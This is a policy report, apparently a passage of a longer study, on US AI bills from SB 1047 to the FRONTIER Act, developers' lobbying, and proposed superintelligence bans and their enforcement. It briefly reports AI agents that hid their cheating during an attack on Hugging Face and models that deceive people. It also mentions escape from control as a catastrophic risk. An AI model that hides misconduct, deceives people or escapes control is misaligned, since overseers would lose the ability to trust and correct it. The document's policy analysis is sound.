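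A clause like section 907, which rules out a ban, would be the easiest sign to recognise in an AI bill. The absence of such a clause is little assurance that a ban will follow, since Congress has never ruled out a federal ban on facial recognition but has never passed one either. Of the three cases, only the CFC treaty had a body that met regularly and had the legal power to turn a partial limit into a ban as soon as enough of its members wanted one.

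## American AI bills since 2024: what developers supported and opposed

In 2023 developers could ask for regulation without taking a position on a specific bill, because no American legislature was close to passing a law on frontier models. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which both houses of the legislature passed that August. Developers have since had to support, oppose or try to amend bills, first in the states and later in Congress.

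### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. California's attorney general could have sued over violations.

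The bill would not have required official approval for a training run or a release, so it was weaker on that point than the licence Altman had requested in the Senate. But it would have barred developers from releasing a model they could not make reasonably safe.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. He agreed that Congress should ideally act, but did not expect it to. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed. Google and Meta also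 opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although his AI company, xAI, would have had to comply.

Kwon's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, which had called for a federal agency. But in August 2024 Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so defeating SB 1047 meant having no such rules for the time being.

In July, Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he changed it. It wanted to remove a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from punishing a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Courts would instead examine the company's precautions after a catastrophe. Legislators removed the agency and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely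 outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

A company that objects to a bill's drafting should be able to name the clause it dislikes, and its opposition should soften once legislators change that clause. Anthropic met this standard, but OpenAI did not. Anthropic's request that penalties apply only after a catastrophe is harder to defend. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too young for detailed rules, which was reasonable in 2024. But such penalties come too late for the disasters it says it fears most, and its own scaling policy at the time required it to act before they happened.

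Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", using the legitimation argument to justify rejecting the regulation.

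### SB 53 and the state laws that followed

Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. His objection that a computing threshold gives false security applies to SB 53 too, so it cannot explain both decisions. The bills' different duties probably explain more. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Unlike the earlier bill, SB 53 does not prohibit releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

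Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under this proposal, each developer would have had only one set of duties to meet and could have chosen which.

California's law is easy to satisfy. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, generally approves of its light touch. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he points out that xAI complies with a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

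New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure rules. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits by outside firms. The developer pays the auditor, and the statute requires only "generally accepted auditing standards" and competent staff. Bullock expects auditors to compete for developers' business by causing them the least trouble. He does not blame the drafters, because he thinks no state government has the expertise to run a technical audit regime for companies based elsewhere. California passed further AI laws in September 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

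In California, a strict bill, SB 1047, failed and a milder one, SB 53, took its place, and developers had worked for something like that outcome. This replaced one kind of regulation with another, since SB 1047 would not have halted training in general. Bullock notes that a later federal bill takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53 and adds audits. Within a year of Newsom signing SB 53, members of Congress were proposing to let a federal official switch a model off. Alarm about new models drove much of this, but legislators evidently did not think SB 53 was enough.

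### How a weak federal law can remove a strict state one

*Pre-emption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a *floor*, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a *ceiling*, which does not. Elsewhere, the substitution claim depends on a guess that passing a mild rule uses up the political will to pass a strict one. A weak ceiling makes the substitution a matter of law, because the mild federal rule overrides stricter state ones.

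There are respectable reasons to want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its estimate that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less convincing because it depends on the group's own assumptions. Bullock makes a better argument that if AI turns out to threaten national security, only the federal government will have the staff and legal powers to deal with it, and that it needs years to build them up. A federal rule that states cannot exceed could therefore be an improvement, provided it is stronger than the state rules it replaces.

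The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years. It set no federal rule in their place. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the freeze. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. At a Senate hearing in early May, Senator Ted Cruz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how harmful a "heavy-handed" system of prior government approval would be. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, but Altman had proposed prior approval to the Senate himself two years earlier.

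Amodei opposed the freeze in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Attorneys general and governors from both parties also opposed it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The Trump administration then tried to get the same result without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill failed.

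In April xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and that the state agreed the same day to suspend enforcement. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before a court had ruled on either suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, however, the known pressure came from the White House, so a stricter state measure can fail without any developer having lobbied against it.

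### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had supported the freeze, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had wanted stronger oversight, published a compromise discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan said she came to support it because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

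In exchange, for three years states would be unable to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development to include training, so a state could not have paused large training runs during that time, even though the federal rules offered in return did not provide for a pause.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but said that as written it was worse than nothing because it would displace too much state law. He would have accepted federal audits, disclosure and incident reports replacing the state versions one for one. He found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

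Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause and introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to give a licensed auditor access to its records, staff and systems. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

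The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. As the text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out, the process has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company if the danger is too close for that. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
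3. A final order, based on a written finding, lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding each time.
4. A court can review the final order. Until then it can hear only constitutional challenges.

This power amounts to a moratorium on one model at a time. It covers both training and release, and extends to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No developer had supported a federal halting power this specific in 2023, though Altman had agreed in general terms that an agency should be able to revoke licences.

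The same section would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Just weeks earlier, on 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it until 1 July. Bullock thought this showed the need for a proper statute, because the company had no due process and the legal basis was doubtful. The FRONTIER Act would replace an improvised power to halt a model with a clearer one that could halt it for longer, so the exclusivity clause does not look like a concession to developers here.

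Under the FRONTIER Act's clause on state law, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, namely disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The audit category includes any catastrophic-risk rule that requires developers to obtain "certification" or "other approval" before training or releasing a model. A state licensing law of the kind Altman once requested would therefore probably be void, but a plain state ban on large training runs fits the three categories less neatly and might survive.

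The bill could also override state laws before their federal replacements were ready. The largest developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and their audits would begin up to a year after the government licensed a suitable auditor, but the pre-emption clause has no such delay. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten that treaty's limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the pre-emption would never expire and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

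Bullock nonetheless called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes him and other supporters of the bill, but no AI developer. This is only slight evidence that developers opposed it, since a company may have other reasons to stay out of a congresswoman's press release. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and Congress had not passed it by December.

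### Anthropic's draft bill

OpenAI published its own federal plan on 2 June 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, a large change from the voluntary partnership it had proposed in 2025. This change makes its old preference for federal law more credible than it was during the fight over SB 1047.

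A week after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that without a strong federal law "states should retain full authority to legislate".

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. (Baker Botts,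 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The draft would override some state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

The casualty threshold attracted the most attention. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, and both follow California's SB 53. In SB 53, the numbers determine which risks a company must plan for, so a high threshold does relatively little harm. In the two federal texts, they also determine when the government may block a model.

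The two federal texts differ more clearly in procedure. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary halt a model before arguing the case, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, read the draft as requiring the department to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, with no deference from the court. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that passing the draft would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the blogger thezvi.

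Bullock was milder at first. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and in the government's authority to write detailed rules. In its defence, he suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust this president with those powers. Anthropic had grounds for distrust. The administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes, and had forced it to withdraw its best models in June. This could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not why evaluators would only register with the government instead of needing a licence, or why states should lose power.

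Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published by thezvi, reproduces all or nearly all of his statement. He said the company had given the draft to a few congressional offices that wanted to see its June framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He conceded that the draft could be improved and promised to rewrite the pre-emption clause to give states a clearer role. He accepted that the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but said courts should apply a meaningful standard. He pointed out that Anthropic had made some changes after the summer's incidents, and that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

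Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This seems to conflict with Baker Botts' summary, in which every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model.

Bullock's tone had changed by 30 November, when Amodei published an essay proposing much stronger legislation. Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but answered that Anthropic had used its influence "to support exactly one federal bill", the October draft, which included none of those proposals. Common Dreams quotes his conclusion that the company's lobbying was consistent with wanting to race, with as little democratic oversight as possible, towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He invited Anthropic to prove him wrong by supporting a strong bill.

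He had found the same text fairly reasonable in October. His view changed mainly because he could now compare it with the law Anthropic said it wanted, which Amodei had since described in detail. Bullock's count also covers only federal bills. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year freeze when larger companies reportedly lobbied for it. A critic can answer that neither position demanded much of Anthropic, since it already published a safety framework and SB 53 could not delay its next model. Two bills, SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, could have kept a model off the market. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in the first and circulated a weaker alternative to the second, though it eventually told the governor that SB 1047 was probably worth having.

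### The developers compared

| Developer | Bill | Public position | Lobbying position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Wanted federal rules | Opposed the bill |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Wanted consistent rules across jurisdictions | Asked California to accept EU or federal commitments as compliance |
| OpenAI | Federal law | 2025: voluntary partnership; 2026: mandatory rules | 2025: asked the White House to override state laws |
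| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Benefits "likely" exceed costs | Asked for less enforcement before harm |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Supported | Endorsed the bill |
| Anthropic | Ten-year freeze | Opposed | Urged a federal transparency rule instead |
| Anthropic | Its own federal draft | States keep their powers unless federal law is strong | Circulated a text weaker than the FRONTIER Act that overrides some state law |
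| Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed | Opposed |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | Ten-year freeze | Preferred national rules | Their lobbyists reportedly backed it |
| xAI | SB 1047; Colorado's AI law | Musk supported SB 1047 | Sued to block the Colorado law |

Developers' public positions differ from their lobbying positions less often than critics of the industry suggest. OpenAI, Google and Meta, for example, opposed SB 1047 openly. The widest gap is Anthropic's in 2026, between a June framework that made pre-emption of state laws conditional on a strong federal law and an October draft that several of its usual allies considered weak. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that the draft should not have overridden any state law by the June framework's standards.

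Companies can also lobby through trade associations or campaign funds. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections for its campaign on AI, then withdrew $25 million, according to a reporter quoted by thezvi. A company that lobbies this way may never have to state a position on the bill, so the table probably understates the opposition.

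The bills give little support to the claim that regulation entrenches large developers. Most of the duties would not apply to small developers, and the FRONTIER Act's most demanding ones would apply only to firms with billions in revenue.

### Which halts were at stake

None of these legislatures was close to passing a general halt to frontier development. A bill to ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, had not become law by December. The states posed a more immediate threat to developers. By October, eight of them were suing OpenAI and asking the court to stop further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. They also asked it to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until the company could ensure that those models shared human values.

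A court order suspending a model's development would have imposed on one company much of what the pause letter had asked of all AI developers. Anthropic's draft might have made such an order unenforceable. Calvin believed one clause was meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Cimino answered that the draft preserved state liability law. But liability usually means paying for harm after it happens, and the states wanted to prevent the harm. The FRONTIER Act's exception for general laws that do not target AI developers would probably have left more room for a suit seeking such an order.

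This is the closest American case to a developer's bill displacing a halt that some authority could have ordered, but the draft did not become law, so it did not displace one. There is also no evidence that Anthropic wrote the clause because of the suit, whose defendant was a competitor.

The prospects for federal pre-emption then worsened. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, which now set a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. On 30 November Amodei said he wanted a strong federal law with states "largely free to adopt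 stronger protections", which is close to Trahan's revision. Anthropic's response to her bill will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either the October draft or the essay.

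## Proposals since 2025 to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories were asking governments to prohibit a whole class of AI that nobody had yet built, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official suspend one dangerous model at a time. More than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the count later passed 71,000.

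Unlike the 2023 letter, the new statement did not name a threshold or a length of time, or ask laboratories to stop anything immediately. A developer could have signed it and continued training larger models, as long as it did not expect the next one to be superintelligent. This probably helped the statement attract so many different signatories, but it left most of the decision about what to prohibit to legislators.

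The statement calls for a moratorium, as this report uses the term, because the prohibition can end when two conditions are met. It does not specify who decides whether they have been met. In 2023 Yann LeCun thought the danger imaginary and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought safety might take decades, so a consensus that included both would take a long time to reach. The second condition, public support, is more unusual. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, but not that the public wants it to exist. Under the statement, a superintelligence that every expert considered safe could stay illegal because people did not want it. This condition follows from the organisers' reasons for the prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists economic displacement and the loss of freedom and dignity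 as well as extinction, and a safety test would settle only some of these concerns.

Other groups ask for more than the statement does. PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Control AI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and license much of the remaining frontier work. David Krueger proposes an indefinite international moratorium on all frontier development, whether or not the next model is likely to be superintelligent. PauseAI and Control AI reject regulation as a substitute for a halt, but both still want it for whatever the halt leaves legal. PauseAI, for example, wants an international agency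 to approve later models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then announced a bill aimed at AI models, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

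The Act combines a ban, a pause and a licensing law, as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

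The Act would pause some training runs smaller than GPT-4's, which the 2023 letter would have allowed. The Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many companies besides the five largest developers can afford.

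The pause could also last far longer than six months. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the last major American regulator that Congress built from scratch, opened in July 2011, a year after its founding law, and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At a similar pace, the pause would last about two and a half years. Its length would depend heavily on the president, who nominates the department's leaders. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who would write lenient rules, and one who supported it could prolong it by leaving some posts vacant.

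The Act's permanent rules for AI short of superintelligence resemble the licensing that Sam Altman asked for in 2023. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Altman had been unclear about whether his proposed agency would act before training or only before release, while the Act has a check at both points. The department could also order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and people who broke it recklessly could go to prison for up to twenty years.

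The definition of superintelligence is important when the prison sentence is that long, and the sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. The first version is in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary for the announcement. The second is in their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

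| Text | Standard | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds human performance, or is easy to modify so that it does | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors' release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds human performance | Most domains |

Critics of a ban object that models already exceed people in some fields, and the first version was open to that objection. A chatbot in 2026 could match a competent person at translation, programming, exam questions and summarising contracts. That is arguably a broad range, so a prosecutor could have claimed that several companies were already selling superintelligence. The later wording is narrower, but "human performance" might still mean the performance of either an average adult or the best specialist.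 Most adults cannot translate Japanese or solve a differential equation, so a model could beat the average person in most domains long before it beat the experts in any of them.

The sponsors' second test covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, regardless of how it compares with people. This is closer to what the signatories of the 2025 statement fear, but nobody can safely test a system for it. An engineer would also have to know before the training run whether the finished system would qualify, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair notice. A supporter could reply that legislators routinely leave such details to an agency, and that the pause at 10^25 operations sets a clear limit until the agency writes them.

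The clause on "precursor characteristics" might therefore have more effect than the ban itself. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence, which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, this might take current products off the market, because existing models deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the summer's attack on Hugging Face. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for, and the sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might then be able to keep a model after correcting it, but no one yet knows how to remove a capacity for deception.

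Sanders and Casar justify the halt partly with the developers' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, quotes commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic, in 2023, to pause scaling, all if safeguards fell behind. It presents the Act as holding the companies to these commitments, but does not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn its own in February. Paul Christiano had predicted that scaling policies would legitimise stopping as well as continuing, and here two legislators used them to argue for stopping. This is some evidence, though from only one case, against the view that a developer's safety policy only makes a ban harder to ask for.

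### How governments could enforce a ban

A law against superintelligence needs some way to stop people before they succeed, because punishing them afterwards might be impossible. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with computing power equal to more than sixteen H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing models.

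The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, someone with sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations and break the rule. A hundred such clusters linked together would need only eighteen days, so inspectors would also have to look for small clusters working together.

Better algorithms would gradually defeat this arrangement. Dean Ball estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a fifth each year. At that rate, work that takes sixteen chips five years would take one year after a year of progress, and about ten weeks after two. Progress would probably slow under a ban, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments. The Institute would still prohibit some research to limit these gains, which is the most intrusive part of its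 plan. The plan proposes whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and intelligence work to verify this prohibition, but that would be much harder than counting chips, because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads.

Enforcers would have some advantages because chips are physical objects. A few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, produce nearly all of the most advanced chips, and they need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could trace chips through production and sales records, then check power use and network traffic for signs of a large training run. Export controls could keep new chips from states outside the treaty. Violators would face sanctions, and both the Institute's plan and Yudkowsky's 2023 article include force as a last resort.

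The United States could do part of this without a treaty. The Act's department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, and American policy would be to use export controls and work with allies to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere. But American inspectors cannot enter Chinese data centres, and export controls would not disable the chips already there. The Institute admits that the political will for its treaty does not exist, and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

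### Objections to a ban

The usual objection to a domestic ban is that China would not observe it. Casar said that people in the technology industry and others had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

If Trump is right about the lead, the objection is weaker against the Act's pause than against its ban. A country far ahead could take a "surgical pause", like the one in the 2023 forum debate, without falling behind. But no lead lasts forever, so the permanent ban depends on other states. The Act's sponsors accept this. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week, and the Act would require the new department and the State Department to seek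 agreements. The ban would take effect before any agreements were reached, so the American government would be negotiating after the United States had already stopped. That could show sincerity or give up its main leverage, depending on how much Chinese leaders fear superintelligence themselves.

A ban would also delay or prevent some of AI's benefits. Casar told reporters that the Act would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using existing models, but a ban would still postpone discoveries that only a more capable system could make.

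A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk to justify the deaths it would allow. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. The assumption most favourable to the objection is that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. The delay would still save more people than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). Control AI's twenty-year delay would have to lower it by almost 15 points. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent could not justify a delay of that length in this way, but someone who puts it at 25 per cent might, if researchers used the time well. Medical progress would in reality be slower than assumed here, which lowers both thresholds, as does counting future generations.

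A ban also gives power to whoever enforces it. The new department could inspect, disconnect and close the most valuable companies in the world, under a president who says he will "only encourage" superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A government might also secretly build what it forbids everyone else to build. This is a serious problem for proposals that authorise a single laboratory, like the one Control AI's Miotti and Wasil made in 2023, because that laboratory would have the strongest models and no competitors. A ban without exceptions allows nobody to have superintelligence, so the enforcer can stop others but gains no new capability of its own. Rival governments inspecting each other would be a better check on cheating than one agency inspecting itself. Whether a ban is safer than leaving the decision to a few companies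 depends mostly on how much one trusts the government enforcing it.

### What the polls measured

Both sides exaggerate how much the polls show. According to thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers of the 2025 statement reported that 64 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The survey, of about 2,000 adults that autumn, asked about "superhuman AI". The 64 per cent combined people who wanted none until it was proven safe and controllable with people who wanted none ever. The 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

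Those first two answers are very different. Someone who thinks AI needs proof of safety, as medicines do, would choose the same option as someone who wants an indefinite moratorium. The result therefore supports licensing about as well as a ban. It does show that very few people wanted the fastest possible development.

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development even with fewer rules. The question did not mention a halt. The two surveys differ too much to compare 80 per cent directly with 64 per cent, but together they suggest that regulation is at least as popular as prohibition. Polls on the pause proposed in the 2023 letter were also hard to compare. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51 per cent of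 American adults supported a pause on AI research, while YouGov found between 58 and 61 per cent with other wordings.

None of these questions had people weigh a ban against its drawbacks, such as a Chinese lead or a twenty-year prison sentence. Campaigners can fairly say that the public is worried, but not that it has endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill.

### Whether careful developers should stop alone

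In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who had summarised the 2023 debate, published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he uses to describe three demands: that companies worried about AI stop whatever their competitors do, that worried employees quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length. Both support working for a global pause and disagree more about tactics than about the goal.

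Alexander calls the global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He expects Plan A to fail, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C, in which careful people at careful companies make the technology as safe as they can. If those people leave and those companies stop, careless people will be left to carry out Plan C. He also argues that stopping unilaterally does not make a global pause more likely.

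The disagreement depends on how much a campaign for unilateral stopping would raise the chance of a global pause and how much it would damage Plan C. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and gives a 95 per cent chance of survival, and that Plan C gives a 75 per cent chance if there is no pause. The overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 75 = 77 per cent. If the campaign doubles the chance of a pause to 20 per cent but lowers survival under Plan C to 72.5 per cent, the overall chance is still 77 per cent, and any further damage to Plan C makes the campaign harmful.

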